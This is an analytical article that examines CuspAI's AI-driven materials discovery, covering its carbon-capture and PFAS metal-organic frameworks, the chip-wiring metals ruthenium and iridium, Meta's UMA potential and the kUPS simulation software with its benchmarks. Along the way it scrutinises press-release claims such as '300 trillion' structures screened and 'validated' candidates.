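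The size of the library evidently did not decide the outcome. The wet-exhaust project started from 300,000 structures, a billionth as many, and ended with two laboratory-tested MOFs that beat some commercial materials. However, it had an easier gas to work with, and beating some commercial materials is a less demanding test than the one Edwards applied. COF-999 is a stronger comparison for capture from air. The Berkeley chemist Omar Yaghi's group built this porous, metal-free powder from organic blocks. It took carbon dioxide from air, released it at 60 °C instead of the more than 100 °C that current plants need, and showed no significant loss of capacity after more than 100 cycles, Scientific American reported.

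David Fairen-Jimenez, a professor of molecular engineering at Cambridge, told Bloomberg that machine learning was "super useful" and had "certainly" sped up the development of new materials. But Fairen-Jimenez thought that radically improving on existing materials was a long and expensive process in which AI could give only limited help, and did not expect "some magic coming from machine learning alone". Fairen-Jimenez has a stake in the field, having founded two materials companies, but does not work with CuspAI or advise it.

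The carbon-capture project fits that assessment. Software can discard bad structures quickly, and the wet-exhaust project shows that it can sometimes point chemists to good ones, but it cannot yet replace the weeks of adjusting solvents, temperatures and ingredients that a new MOF may need before it crystallises. Welling told *The Economist* in 2025 that "recipes are very finicky." Small differences in humidity or air quality can ruin a synthesis. At that time CuspAI planned to design materials to order and leave the testing and manufacturing to larger companies.

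### Kemira's brief

Kemira, a Finnish maker of water-treatment chemicals, announced a partnership with CuspAI on 9 July 2025 (Kemira, 2025). The work would begin on computers, and the first project would focus on PFAS. Kemira said that AI could shorten materials discovery, which can take up to a decade, to as little as six months.

Kemira announced the result on 21 May 2026, in a release that Water Online carried as *New AI-Designed Materials Show Promising Potential To Remove 'Forever Chemicals'* (2026). Kemira had asked for materials that would remove specific PFAS from water at concentrations below one part per billion and would be stable in water, environmentally compatible, possible to synthesise and cost-effective. CuspAI again chose MOFs. It explored a design space of about 300 trillion structures and delivered more than 5,000 new designs, with property data for three target molecules,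 GenX, PFBS and PFOS. The companies narrowed these designs to about 20 "priority candidates" for further development and testing. They said the work took six months, but did not say when it began in the ten months between the two announcements.

The three targets include both long-chain and short-chain PFAS. PFOS has a chain of eight carbon atoms, while PFBS, which manufacturers adopted as a substitute, has four. GenX, another replacement chemical, has a short chain interrupted by an oxygen atom. Granular activated carbon, today's leading treatment, generally holds long chains better than short ones, so a material that could hold all three would have an advantage. Kemira, which already regenerates used carbon, said it started the project to look for more selective and longer-lasting alternatives.

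Activated carbon is hard to compete with because it is cheap and water companies know how to use it. A MOF is usually made as a fine powder, which engineers must form into pellets before water can flow through a bed of it. The MOF must not leach metal into the water, and it must remove nearly all of a pollutant that is already scarce, because the limits US regulators announced in 2024 are in parts per trillion. Kemira's chief executive, Antti Salminen, nevertheless said the company now had "a credible path toward a next-generation PFAS remediation product".

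The project also identified new functional groups, small clusters of atoms attached to a larger structure, that may be useful even if the MOFs are not. Kemira thinks it could develop them into other adsorption products. If one of them binds PFAS well, a chemist could try attaching it to a cheaper solid.

### From "priority" to "validated"

Two months later the same 20 candidates appeared in CuspAI's announcement of the Foundry, with a different adjective.

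| Date | Where | Description of the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2026 | Kemira's release, in Water Online | "selected priority candidates now advancing to further development" |
| 20 July 2026 | CuspAI's release, in North American Clean Energy | "validated novel candidates for further testing and validation" |
| 20 July 2026 | Coyne, for the investor Kleiner Perkins | "candidate designs now advancing into development" |
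| 20 July 2026 | TNW | "validated candidates" |

In July, CuspAI oddly described the candidates as validated while also saying they were being sent for validation. It may have meant that they had passed a set of computer checks. TNW left out the second part, so its readers could easily have concluded that 20 materials had already worked in a laboratory. Coyne, an investor with an incentive to present the result favorably, stayed closer to the May wording.

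None of these accounts reports that anyone had made any of the 20 MOFs or measured how much PFAS they removed. The "full property data" in Kemira's release describe designs from a project that began as computer work, and testing belonged to the next phase. A laboratory could have made a few of the MOFs between May and July, but CuspAI would probably have mentioned a successful PFAS measurement when it announced $450 million in funding. On the public evidence, all 20 were still candidates. eWeek's *CuspAI Raises $450M as AI Materials Discovery Enters Its Validation Phase* (2026) was more careful than most coverage. It noted that the project did not establish durability, manufacturing cost or performance in a commercial treatment plant, which are questions that arise only after someone has made the material.

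The claimed time saving is also hard to assess. In its July release, CuspAI compares its six months with a process that "previously took the customer years", but neither company has identified an earlier Kemira search that went as far. If the comparison is with finding a laboratory-tested material, the six-month project stopped before reaching that stage.

### Where 300 trillion comes from

The figure of 300 trillion almost certainly counts the structures that could be made from a set of building blocks, not those examined in each search, since two searches for such different materials are unlikely to have examined the same number. A note in Kemira's release puts the number of possible MOFs at "hundreds of trillions", whatever their use. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) counted more than 100 trillion possible MOFs in *Computational Screening of Trillions of Metal-Organic Frameworks for High-Performance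 Methane Storage*, a search for ways to store natural gas. The same Korean group wrote Pormake, the program that assembled CuspAI's structures for Open DAC 2025. With a somewhat larger catalogue of blocks, the same way of counting would give 300 trillion for carbon dioxide, PFAS or anything else.

An invented catalogue shows how quickly the combinations grow. Suppose there are 300 topologies, and each has four kinds of position to fill, two for nodes and two for linkers. If 1,000 different blocks fit each kind of position, the number of possible MOFs is

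300 × 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 300 trillion

Doubling the number of blocks for each position would multiply the number of possible combinations by 16, to 4,800 trillion, whether or not any had been simulated. In practice, a block fits a position only if it has the right number of connections, and many of the combinations would collapse or be impossible to make. For comparison, one curated database contains more than 40,000 MOFs reported in the experimental literature by early 2024.

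CuspAI said in its July release that it was able to "screen" 300 trillion structures. This can only mean that the search could choose any of them, because nobody could check them all. At one simulation per second, 300 trillion simulations would take about 9.5 million years, or 950 years on ten thousand processors each running one per second. Finishing within Kemira's six months would require 19 million simulations every second.

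Testing only a well-chosen fraction of the possible structures is reasonable, because a customer needs only one that works. Even if only one in a million were good enough, there would still be 300 million of them. Lee and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the best structures found so far, recombines their building blocks and repeats, with a machine-learning model to estimate how well each structure would perform. They found 96 MOFs that, in calculations, would store more methane than the record holder. A generative model like CuspAI's learns which combinations of blocks tend to do well and proposes more of them. Neither method can show that it has found the best structure, and both depend on the accuracy of the model that scores the candidates. A scoring error can be worse than a random miss, because the search will favour whatever structures the model overrates.

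Kemira's release says CuspAI generated and simulated a "record amount" of structures for the project but doesn't give the number, which would be the best measure of the effort involved. The 5,000 designs CuspAI delivered amount to one in every 60 billion possible structures.

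## 2025 to 2026: the turn to materials for computer chips

When Kemira announced its 20 PFAS candidates in May 2026, CuspAI was already moving into materials for computer chips. Edwards told Bloomberg that July, in a report carried by The Star, that the company had pivoted over the past year because of intense demand from chipmakers and their suppliers, who were "frantically searching for new materials".

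In June 2024, when carbon capture was CuspAI's first project, Edwards told DIGITIMES that the company already saw opportunities in semiconductor manufacturing, as well as in green hydrogen and synthetic fuels. Accounts from September 2025 disagree about whether it had chip partnerships yet. CuspAI wrote on 10 September that it had "active partnerships" with leading companies in several industries, including semiconductors, but Edwards told Fortune (2025) that it was looking at partnerships there. Business Weekly's *CuspAI confirms $100m+ raise from global heavyweights as Hyundai joins throng* also described the chip partnerships as still to come. It reported that Martin van den Brink, a former president of the chip-equipment maker ASML, had become an adviser. By December CuspAI said it had "significantly expanded" its chip work, which covered logic, memory, wiring, packaging, power delivery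 and cooling.

Much of the demand comes from the AI boom. Severe shortages, especially of memory chips, pushed down the shares of many technology companies in the week before the Foundry's launch. Kioxia, a Japanese memory maker that joined the Foundry, said it hoped for "new possibilities in semiconductor memory materials" in a statement on the website of imec, a Belgian chip-research centre. Factories need years to adopt a new material, so CuspAI's work could not have relieved the 2026 shortage, though it may help with later generations of chips.

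Chips also make commercial sense for a materials designer, although Edwards did not give this as a reason. A carbon-capture or water-treatment material has to be cheap by the tonne. A 2-nanometre (nm) film of ruthenium covering a standard 300-millimetre silicon wafer weighs about 2 milligrams, so a chipmaker can afford a very expensive material if it works. Other firms have noticed the opportunity. LaPedus's *CuspAI, Others Form Materials Discovery Foundry* mentions SandboxAQ, an American company with government funding for a similar platform.

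### The 80% figure

Reports differ on how much of CuspAI's work now concerns chips. According to The Star, Edwards said that 80% of the company's efforts this year would go "towards material discovery". *CuspAI Raises $450 Million At $2.6 Billion Valuation* (Scott, 2026) gives 80% as the share of research devoted to semiconductor projects. Neither report quotes Edwards directly.

The Star printed Bloomberg's text, so its wording is probably closer to the interview. But that wording is not very informative, since discovering materials is CuspAI's whole business. Scott's version would be more natural to report, and his article includes details missing from The Star, so it may be based on a fuller account. CuspAI's turn to chips is clear either way, but the 80% figure is not a reliable measure of it.

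Scott also writes that in its earlier search for carbon capture materials, CuspAI made six of the ten MOFs it selected. Edwards had told Bloomberg only that the number was fewer than ten. Six out of ten is a good result for a first attempt. The project took six months, the same time CuspAI gave for SkyVault, so the two are almost certainly the same project. Scott also reports that Kemira was expected to make and test the 20 PFAS candidates during 2026.

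### Ruthenium and iridium

CuspAI's only specific announced aim for chips is to reduce or eliminate the use of rare metals with supply-chain risks, such as ruthenium and iridium. Chipmakers use ruthenium in the lining of copper wires and as a protective cap on the mirrored masks that print the finest patterns. In magnetic memory, a ruthenium layer a few atoms thick separates two magnetic layers. Iridium is used more outside chips than in them. Manufacturers melt oxides in iridium crucibles to grow the crystals for phones' radio filters, because few other metals withstand the heat. An alloy of iridium and manganese holds the magnetisation steady in some magnetic sensors and memory.

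Both metals are by-products of platinum and palladium mining. Most of the supply comes from South Africa, with smaller amounts from Zimbabwe and Russia. Mines produce roughly 30 tonnes of ruthenium and 7 or 8 tonnes of iridium a year, and they cannot easily produce more without mining more platinum ore. In February 2025, floods interrupted production at Amandelbult, a large South African platinum mine. Ruthenium's price rose steeply that year, partly because of demand from makers of hard disks, which also contain it. Iridium remained far more expensive, at several thousand dollars an ounce.

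Chips contain very little ruthenium. Ten 2 nm films on each of a million wafers would contain about 20 kilograms of it. Even if the machines wasted 90% of the metal, they would use less than 1% of a year's supply. Chipmakers are therefore more at risk of an interruption in one country stopping a production line than of the world running out. Solid ruthenium wires would need more metal than linings do.

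### Why narrow copper wires resist more

A leading processor can contain more than 60 miles of wiring, according to Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-production equipment. Halving a wire's width and height cuts its cross-section to a quarter, so the resistance of each millimetre quadruples. In very narrow wires, the resistance increases even more because the metal's resistivity also rises.

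An electron in a large piece of copper travels about 40 nm on average, a distance called the mean free path, before something deflects it, usually the vibration of the atoms. In a wire much narrower than 40 nm, the electron tends to hit a side wall first, and it can lose its forward motion if the wall is rough. It can also lose forward motion at the boundaries between the small crystals, or grains, that make up the metal. *Role of surface states and band modulations in ultrathin ruthenium interconnects* (2026) says that copper faces a critical challenge when the metal pitch falls below 30 nm. The pitch is the width of one wire plus the gap to the next, so at a 30 nm pitch the wires are roughly 15 nm wide.

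A rough formula for the resistivity of a narrow wire is

ρ ≈ ρ₀ + C × ρ₀λ / w

where ρ₀ is the bulk resistivity (the value for a large piece), λ is the mean free path, w is the wire's width, and C is a number that depends on the roughness of the walls and on the grains. In a wide wire the second term vanishes and only ρ₀ matters. In a very narrow one the second term dominates, and the best metal is the one with the lowest product of resistivity and mean free path. *Epitaxial metals for interconnects beyond Cu* (2020) describes the search for copper's successor as largely a search for metals with a low value of this product.

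The product is also easier to calculate than the resistivity. In the simplest theory of metals,

ρ₀ = m / (ne²τ) and λ = vτ, so ρ₀λ = mv / (ne²)

where m, e and v are the mass, charge and speed of the electrons, n is their number per unit of volume, and τ is the average time between collisions. The collision time cancels out. That is convenient because τ depends on how electrons interact with every possible vibration of the crystal, a calculation that *First principles evaluation of fcc ruthenium for use in advanced interconnects* (2020) calls computationally demanding. But v and n still come from the electrons, so the machine-learned potentials that CuspAI helped to develop for carbon capture cannot supply them.

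The values below combine measured resistivities with DFT calculations by the physicist Daniel Gall, which *Epitaxial metals for interconnects beyond Cu* draws on. Ruthenium has a range because its mean free path depends on the direction electrons travel through the crystal.

| Metal | Bulk resistivity (microohm-cm) | Mean free path (nm) | Product (microohm-cm × nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 1.68 | 39.9 | 67 |
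| Ruthenium | 7.8 | 4.9 to 6.6 | 38 to 51 |
| Iridium | 5.2 | 7.1 | 37 |
| Molybdenum | 5.3 | 11.2 | 60 |

In bulk, ruthenium's resistivity is nearly five times copper's. But its electrons travel only a few nanometres between collisions, so a narrow wire disturbs them much less. The product of resistivity and that distance is 23% to 43% lower for ruthenium than for copper, and lower still for iridium. On this measure, the two metals CuspAI wants to remove are among the best elements available.

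A low product is not enough to make ruthenium the better choice at the widths chipmakers need now. Copper has another handicap, the lining that keeps its atoms out of the rest of the chip and helps the metal stick. The lining conducts poorly and does not shrink in step with the wire. Suppose that a trench is 12 nm wide and 12 nm deep, and that C is 1.5, a plausible value for rough walls and grains about as long as the wire is wide. A 2 nm lining on the floor and both sides leaves the copper a channel only 8 nm wide and 10 nm deep. The formula then gives these results:

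| Metal in the trench | Resistivity (microohm-cm) | Resistance per micrometre of wire (ohms) |
|---|---|---|
| Copper, if it needed no lining | 10 | 700 |
| Copper with a 2 nm lining | 14 | 1,780 |
| Ruthenium without a lining | 13 to 14 | 870 to 990 |
| Molybdenum without a lining | 13 | 890 |

Unlined copper would still have lower resistance than ruthenium. Lined copper has about twice ruthenium's resistance, mostly because the lining takes up so much of the trench. Ruthenium's low product of resistivity and electron mean free path brings its resistance close enough to unlined copper's that it has the advantage over lined copper by not needing a lining.

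This simplified example gives every metal the same walls and grains, and ignores the thin adhesive layer that ruthenium may need and the small current that the lining carries. *Role of surface states and band modulations in ultrathin ruthenium interconnects* notes that resistivity at this scale is still difficult to predict, and explores whether electrons confined to ruthenium's surface could improve its conductivity. Ruthenium's resistivity also depends on how its atoms are arranged. *First principles evaluation of fcc ruthenium for use in advanced interconnects* calculates that ruthenium with its atoms packed like copper's would have only about twice copper's bulk resistivity.

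Molybdenum is far more plentiful than ruthenium, and in 2025 Lam Research, a toolmaker that later joined the Foundry, launched a machine for depositing molybdenum in chips. Small grains or impurities may make the metal perform worse in practice than the formula suggests. Even so, a new compound meant to replace ruthenium would also have to outperform molybdenum, which chipmakers can already buy.

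### What else a chip material has to do

Most of the requirements for a new wire material come from how chips are manufactured. Chipmakers build the wiring on top of finished transistors, which generally cannot withstand much more than 400 °C. Chemists often make new inorganic compounds in furnaces at twice that temperature or more, so a crystal that is easy to make as a powder may be impossible to make on a chip. The material also has to fill billions of trenches without leaving gaps. One common method is to pass a metal-containing vapour over the wafer, where it breaks down and leaves the metal behind. This requires a suitable chemical to carry each element, so a compound of three elements needs three chemicals, and the proportions must stay correct at the bottom of every trench.

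Ruthenium adheres poorly to the silicon oxide used as insulation, so engineers often put down a thin layer of another material first, which takes up some of the space saved by omitting the lining. The finished ruthenium must withstand polishing and the heat of later steps without peeling or reacting with the materials around it. Stray metal atoms can ruin transistors and spread between wafers through shared machines. Some of the chemicals that etch or polish ruthenium can also turn it into ruthenium tetroxide, a toxic gas.

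A chip's wires carry so much current for their size that moving electrons can push the wires' atoms along until a gap opens, a process called electromigration. *First-principles high-throughput screening of ruthenium compounds for advanced interconnects* (2026) uses cohesive energy, the energy that holds a material's atoms together, as a stand-in for resistance to electromigration. That works for a first ranking on a computer, but to qualify a material for production, engineers run test wires at high temperature and current until they fail, estimate the lifetime under normal conditions, and check that nearly every chip on a wafer works.

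All this usually takes years. IBM took 11 years to go from a reliable barrier for copper to announcing copper-wired chips. *Finite Size Effects in Highly Scaled Ruthenium Interconnects* (2017) examined very narrow ruthenium wires, and papers from March 2026 still describe ruthenium as a candidate for the next generation. Chipmakers can also reverse a change. Intel used cobalt for the narrowest wires in its 10-nanometre chips, then returned to copper, with cobalt around it, in a later process.

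According to Sacra's *Investor ties unlock semiconductor pilots*, new chip materials are usually adopted through long joint development with chipmakers and equipment teams. This gives CuspAI a good reason to want such companies as partners. Applied Materials, which joined the Foundry, says it hopes to dramatically shorten the time "from concept to viable new materials", but its statement gives no target.

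### The industry is adopting ruthenium

While CuspAI looks for ways to remove ruthenium, chipmakers have begun using more of it. In 2024 Applied Materials announced what it called the industry's first use of ruthenium in high-volume chip production. Its 2 nm lining of ruthenium and cobalt is a third thinner than the previous lining, which leaves more room for copper. The company said that its system cut wire resistance by up to 25%, that all the leading logic chipmakers were adopting it, and that deliveries had begun with the 3 nm generation.

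Some of the newest computer searches also focus on ruthenium compounds rather than alternatives to ruthenium. *First-principles high-throughput screening of ruthenium compounds for advanced interconnects* extends earlier work on two-element compounds to combinations of ruthenium with two or three other elements. It screens them for strong bonds and a low product of resistivity and mean free path. Such a compound could reduce the amount of ruthenium in a wire, but the chipmaker would still depend on the same mines.

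CuspAI's aim can still make sense, because a substitute becomes more valuable to chipmakers as they rely more on a metal from so few places. Applied Materials could sell equipment for the substitute as readily as for ruthenium. But replacing only the lining would take a different material from replacing the wire, since a lining must stick to copper and block its atoms, while a wire must conduct well in a trench 12 nm wide. TNW and The Star report that CuspAI aims to reduce the use of these metals, but they don't say which part of a chip it has in mind.

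### No published chip material

CuspAI has not published a result on a chip material. In December 2025 it promised to share more of its semiconductor work during 2026. Its posts up to 10 June 2026 cover simulation software and the PFAS project, but give no formula, predicted property or laboratory measurement for a chip material. The July announcements added partners and the aim of replacing rare metals, but included no candidate material. Scott wrote at the time that none of CuspAI's projects had produced a candidate ready to leave the laboratory.

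Customers' secrecy could explain some of this. Geetika Gupta, a senior director at Nvidia, told Bloomberg that companies treat much of the relevant information as "a secret sauce", and a chipmaker with a promising replacement for ruthenium would have good reason to hide it from competitors. CuspAI may therefore have results it cannot release, but its public record in chips consists of customers' interest and its own description of the work. It has published more on carbon capture and on PFAS.

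## April to July 2026: the software that proposes and simulates materials

CuspAI has published far more about its simulation software than about the chip materials it is looking for. On 23 April 2026 it released kUPS, a program for simulating atoms and molecules, under a licence that lets anyone use and change the code, so chemists can download it and check it. In July, when it launched the Foundry, the company described MIRA, the proprietary agent that runs a whole search. Nearly everything outsiders know about MIRA comes from a few sentences in the company's press release, which North American Clean Energy printed in full.

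According to CuspAI, a partner states what it needs, and MIRA then generates candidate structures, predicts their properties, selects the most promising candidates, designs a synthesis route for each and sends the work to a suitable laboratory. The results go back into its models, and the cycle repeats.

### From a request to a structure

A search applies only the conditions it is given. One of CuspAI's sample requests is for a semiconductor with a target bandgap, the energy needed to free an electron so that it can carry current. A material could meet that request and still need a 900 °C furnace or ruin the transistors underneath. MIRA may return a long list of such materials unless the partner thinks to exclude them. A cost limit is also difficult because the price of a new polymer depends on a manufacturing process that nobody has designed yet. CuspAI has not published a specification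 in the form MIRA receives it. The nearest public example is Kemira's list of requirements for its PFAS material.

MIRA's agents search a database of existing materials and generate new ones, according to Coyne, the investor. CuspAI has documented one generator, the transformer that generated MOFs for Open DAC 2025, but has not said whether MIRA uses it. It has published no generator for semiconductors, catalysts or polymers. In its release, the company says only that the generative models learned from "the world's most comprehensive experimental dataset", a reference to the crystal databases it has exclusive rights to train AI on.

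Measured crystals are good training data because they all exist. But a database of them doesn't include structures that chemists tried and failed to make, so a model trained on it can learn little about the limits of what can be made. The model can also propose something very close to its training data, as MatterGen may have done with its one laboratory-tested crystal.

### UMA

MIRA needs a structure's energy to predict how the structure will behave. CuspAI said in July that the Foundry "will leverage" UMA, Meta's openly released machine-learned potential. That statement does not establish what CuspAI used for earlier projects such as Kemira's.

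Wood, Dzamba and colleagues (2025) trained UMA on nearly 500 million structures containing more than 30 billion atoms. The structures came from five datasets: inorganic crystals, separate molecules, crystals made of molecules, molecules on catalyst surfaces, and gases in MOFs (the Open DAC 2025 data). Together they cover almost every pairing of non-radioactive elements.

The same atoms can have different energies in two of the datasets, because every DFT calculation approximates part of the interaction between electrons, and chemists prefer different approximations for crystals and for molecules. Wood and colleagues therefore labeled each structure to show which dataset's settings the network should imitate. A user also has to choose a label, and the difference between energies calculated under different labels isn't meaningful.

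The network starts by giving each atom a list of numbers that depends on its element. Each layer updates an atom's list using the lists of atoms less than 0.6 nanometres (nm) away, so after several layers the list also reflects more distant surroundings. The network then converts the lists into an energy. The small and medium versions of UMA calculate forces from how steeply that energy changes as each atom moves, which stops a simulation from gaining or losing energy through inconsistent forces.

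A bigger network can fit more kinds of chemistry but takes longer to run. Wood and colleagues reduced the conflict with what they call a mixture of linear experts. An ordinary layer multiplies its input x by one table of weights. UMA has several tables, W₁, W₂ and so on, and blends them:

output = (α₁W₁ + α₂W₂ + …) x

The proportions α add up to 1. They depend on the structure's elements, electric charge, spin (which reflects unpaired electrons) and dataset label, but not on where the atoms are. A program can therefore blend the tables once and use the result for a whole simulation in which the atoms move but none enter or leave. The medium version has 1.4 billion weights, but only about 50 million are active for any given structure. On one Nvidia H100, an AI chip, the latest small version can simulate 1,000 atoms at 24 steps a second.

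Wood and colleagues tested the model on structures they held back from training and gave a rough target for the error acceptable in practical work. The ranges below cover two small versions and one medium version.

| Prediction | Average error (eV) | Target (eV) |
|---|---|---|
| Inorganic crystals, energy per atom | 0.017 to 0.020 | 0.010 to 0.020 |
| Molecular crystals, energy per atom | about 0.001 | 0.001 to 0.003 |
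| Molecules with unfamiliar compositions, total energy | 0.044 to 0.074 | 0.043 |
| Unfamiliar catalysts, adsorption energy | 0.046 to 0.069 | 0.100 |
| Unfamiliar MOFs, adsorption energy | 0.29 to 0.30 | 0.100 |

UMA is accurate enough to usefully filter inorganic crystals, since researchers often keep anything within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull. For MOFs, its error is about three times the target. UMA's predictions for three well-known MOFs in the Open DAC 2025 work were good, but those were easy cases, whereas this test used the MOFs least like the training data. A generative model is supposed to propose unfamiliar MOFs, so this test is closer to CuspAI's situation. It may overstate the error, though, because it appears to come from the 2023 version of Open DAC, whose adsorption energies the same researchers later corrected by more than 0.1 eV at the median.

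Wood and colleagues also note that the model treats two parts of a structure as if they did not interact when they are more than 0.6 nm apart with nothing in between. This would affect a molecule that starts 0.7 nm from a catalyst's surface. Some MOF pores are about 1.2 nm across, so a gas molecule in the middle is right at this limit. The network also handles each value of charge and spin separately, so it may do badly on values that were missing from its training data. Like other potentials of its kind, UMA cannot predict a bandgap, and CuspAI hasn't said what MIRA uses for that.

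### Carbon dioxide enters a MOF

To predict how much gas a MOF will hold, researchers need more than the energy of one molecule at one position. They commonly use grand-canonical Monte Carlo, a simulation in which molecules can enter and leave. They fix the temperature, the volume of the MOF and the state of the gas outside, and let the number of molecules inside vary. The program makes random changes rather than following each molecule's path through the pores, and accepts or rejects each change by a rule that eventually produces the right averages.

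The version that comes with kUPS makes four kinds of change, according to CuspAI's *Packaged Simulations*. It can shift a molecule, rotate it, move it to a random place elsewhere in the MOF, or exchange a molecule with the gas outside. An exchange is equally likely to be an insertion or a deletion. For an insertion, the program puts a carbon dioxide molecule at a random position and angle, calculates how much the total energy changes, and keeps the molecule with probability

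P = min(1, [fV / (kT(N + 1))] × exp(−ΔU/kT))

The symbols have these meanings:

- f is the fugacity of carbon dioxide outside, its pressure corrected for the attraction and repulsion between gas molecules. At low pressure the two are almost the same.
- V is the volume of the simulated piece of MOF, and N is the number of carbon dioxide molecules already in it.
- ΔU is the change in energy caused by the insertion, negative if the MOF attracts the molecule.
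- T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant.

The formula printed in CuspAI's *kups.mcmc.probability*, part of the program's reference manual, leaves out the kT under fV, but the code includes it.

fV/kT is the average number of carbon dioxide molecules in an equal volume of the gas outside. The exponential raises the odds where the MOF attracts the molecule and lowers them where it doesn't. The N + 1 is there because a later deletion could remove any of the N + 1 molecules. All of these terms follow from a condition called detailed balance, which requires each change to happen as often as its reverse at equilibrium. *Metropolis Acceptance Criteria*, in the manual for another simulation program, Cassandra, sets out this condition.

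To put illustrative numbers in, take an empty cube of MOF 3 nm on a side, at 25 °C, in ordinary air, where carbon dioxide has a pressure of about 40 pascals. The volume is 27 cubic nanometres, and fV/kT comes to 0.00026, so a cube of air that size nearly always contains no carbon dioxide at all. Suppose the random position has an energy of −0.2 eV. Since kT is 0.0257 eV, the exponential is about 2,400, and

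P = 0.00026 × 2,400 = 0.63

The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and keeps the molecule if the number is below 0.63. If one molecule were already inside and the energy change were the same, the probability would be half as large. In exhaust gas with 15% carbon dioxide, the expression would exceed 200, so the program would always accept the insertion.

Most attempts fail because the random position overlaps an atom of the MOF, so a simulation may need a million steps or more. The predicted uptake is the average of N over those steps. A second simulation at a higher temperature predicts how much gas would remain after heating. The difference between the two amounts is what a carbon-capture plant could collect in each cycle.

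The exponential magnifies errors in the energy here too. An error of 0.1 eV, Wood and colleagues' target, would change the 0.63 to about 31 or 0.013, making a likely insertion either certain or very unlikely. An error of 0.29 eV would change the result by a factor of about 80,000.

*MLIP-MC* (Edwards, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by running this kind of simulation on three MOFs with six general-purpose potentials and comparing the results with those from potentials trained specially for those MOFs. (Connor Edwards, of Adelaide University, is not CuspAI's chief executive.) Two of the six filled the pores completely even at low pressure, and another left them empty. None of these three was trained on data for gas in a MOF. Two of Meta's Open DAC models, which were trained on such data, did best. The 2025 model reproduced the main behaviour of two MOFs but overestimated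 how strongly the third binds carbon dioxide. The general-purpose models' errors grew roughly in proportion to the number of molecules in the pores, so a model that looks accurate for one molecule can still be wrong about a full pore.

UMA was not among the six, though Meta trained it partly on the same data as the best of them. The Adelaide group concluded that such models need further training on the specific material before anyone relies on their predictions. A company could do this for a few final candidates, but it would add a lot of work to a search through thousands of MOFs.

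### How kUPS works

The usual programs for molecular simulation each specialise. One follows the motion of atoms, another does Monte Carlo, and researchers who need both have to write code to connect them. kUPS gives every operation the same form:

new state = operation(random key, state)

The state fully describes the simulation at one moment, including the positions of the atoms and the temperature. The random key is a number that determines every random choice in the step. Each operation depends only on the state and the key, so researchers can chain operations in any order that makes physical sense.

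CuspAI's tutorial *Propagators* builds a simple simulation of moving atoms this way. One operation changes the atoms' momentum for half a time step, another moves them for a full step, another recalculates the forces, and the momentum operation then runs again. This simulation conserves energy, but a researcher can hold the temperature steady instead by adding a thermostat operation, without changing the others. The same approach can alternate Monte Carlo insertions with ordinary motion, which would let a MOF flex around the gas. The ready-made gas simulation in kUPS moves only the gas, although flexing made a noticeable difference to some of the MOFs in Open DAC 2025.

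kUPS should repeat a simulation exactly when given the same key and state, which helps with debugging. CuspAI's claim that this holds on any hardware is probably too strong, because different chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, and a simulation of many moving atoms quickly amplifies tiny differences.

kUPS gets most of its speed from running many simulations together. A graphics processor does thousands of small calculations at once, and one structure of a hundred atoms is too small to use its full capacity. kUPS puts the atoms of many structures into one long table, with a column showing which structure each atom belongs to, and advances all of them with a single command. In a Monte Carlo run, it still accepts or rejects each structure's insertion separately, as CuspAI's *Monte Carlo Moves* explains.

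CuspAI's *Handbook* describes a drawback of this approach. To run fast, kUPS has to compile each step in advance, and the compiled step works only with tables of a fixed size. Inserting a molecule adds atoms, so kUPS keeps spare rows for molecules that might enter. If the rows run out, it stops, enlarges the table and tries again.

*A GPU-Native Nested Sampling Framework for Finite-Temperature Materials Modelling* (Unglert, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) gives independent evidence that batching speeds up simulations. The researchers cite kUPS as an example of the approach but did not test it. When they ran a machine-learned potential in the conventional way, on one 32-atom silicon structure at a time, the graphics processor was active for only about 16% of the time. The rest was spent preparing and launching the calculation. Their own program took 0.62 milliseconds per structure when it ran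 structures one at a time and 0.14 milliseconds when it ran them in batches of 64.

Batches larger than 32 to 64 structures, however, brought no further gain for that potential. A batch of 64 contains about 2,000 atoms. If the limit depends on the total number of atoms, about 10 to 20 MOFs of around 100 atoms each would fill the processor. CuspAI advertises "thousands of independent simulations" as one computation. That could be a real advantage with simple force formulas, but a large neural network would probably fill the processor long before the batch reached thousands of simulations.

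### The two benchmarks

CuspAI published two speed tests in its blog post on kUPS, alongside the April release. Both were on MOFs and used one Nvidia L4, a fairly modest graphics processor.

| | Motion of atoms | Gas adsorption |
|---|---|---|
| System | One MOF, 114 atoms | The same MOF repeated 27 times, 3,078 atoms, with about 30 carbon dioxide molecules |
| Compared with | ASE, a standard Python toolkit | RASPA, a widely used Monte Carlo program |
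| Hardware for the comparison program | The same graphics processor | One processor core |
| Speed of kUPS | 1.8 times | 49 times |

The comparison with ASE looks fair because both programs used the same machine-learned potential, MACE, and kUPS ran without batching. The gain therefore came from less overhead between steps, and batching should increase it.

The figure of 49 compares a whole graphics processor with a single core of an ordinary processor. RASPA runs on one core at a time, but a server has dozens, and a researcher screening MOFs can run a separate simulation on each. Against 24 cores used this way, the 49-fold lead falls to about twofold.

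CuspAI also doesn't say which version of RASPA it compared with kUPS. *Efficient Implementation of Monte Carlo Algorithms on Graphical Processing Units* reports that a simulation of carbon dioxide in a zeolite, a porous mineral, took 329 seconds in RASPA-2 and 76 seconds in RASPA-3. If CuspAI used RASPA-2, kUPS's lead over RASPA-3 might be closer to 11 times than 49.

Li and colleagues introduced gRASPA, a program that already did this work on graphics processors. In their longer test, it ran 19 times as fast as RASPA-2 and four to five times as fast as RASPA-3. It also has a mode for running hundreds or thousands of simulations on one card. CuspAI's blog post nonetheless presents kUPS as bringing graphics processors to a class of simulations that had been "architecturally locked" to ordinary processors. CuspAI has not published a direct test of kUPS against gRASPA on the same card, which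 would be more useful.

The benchmark also falls short of the accuracy that MIRA needs. The ready-made gas simulation in kUPS uses a classical force field, not UMA. With classical formulas, moving one atom among 1,000 changes only its 999 pairings with the others, so the program can ignore the remaining 498,501 pairs. With most machine-learned potentials, the program has to recalculate the energy of the whole structure. With UMA, it also can't keep using the same blended weights after an insertion, because the insertion changes the structure's composition.

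The Adelaide group reported that Meta's full Open DAC 2025 model took 0.14 seconds per step on an Nvidia A100, and each simulation had 1.1 million steps. If every step needed the model, simulating one MOF at one pressure would take nearly two days. Screening 5,000 MOFs, the number of designs CuspAI delivered to Kemira, would take about 25 years on one processor, or a little over a week on 1,000 of them. A sensible search would use the classical force field first and run the neural network only on the MOFs that pass, though errors in the simpler formulas could rule out some good MOFs.

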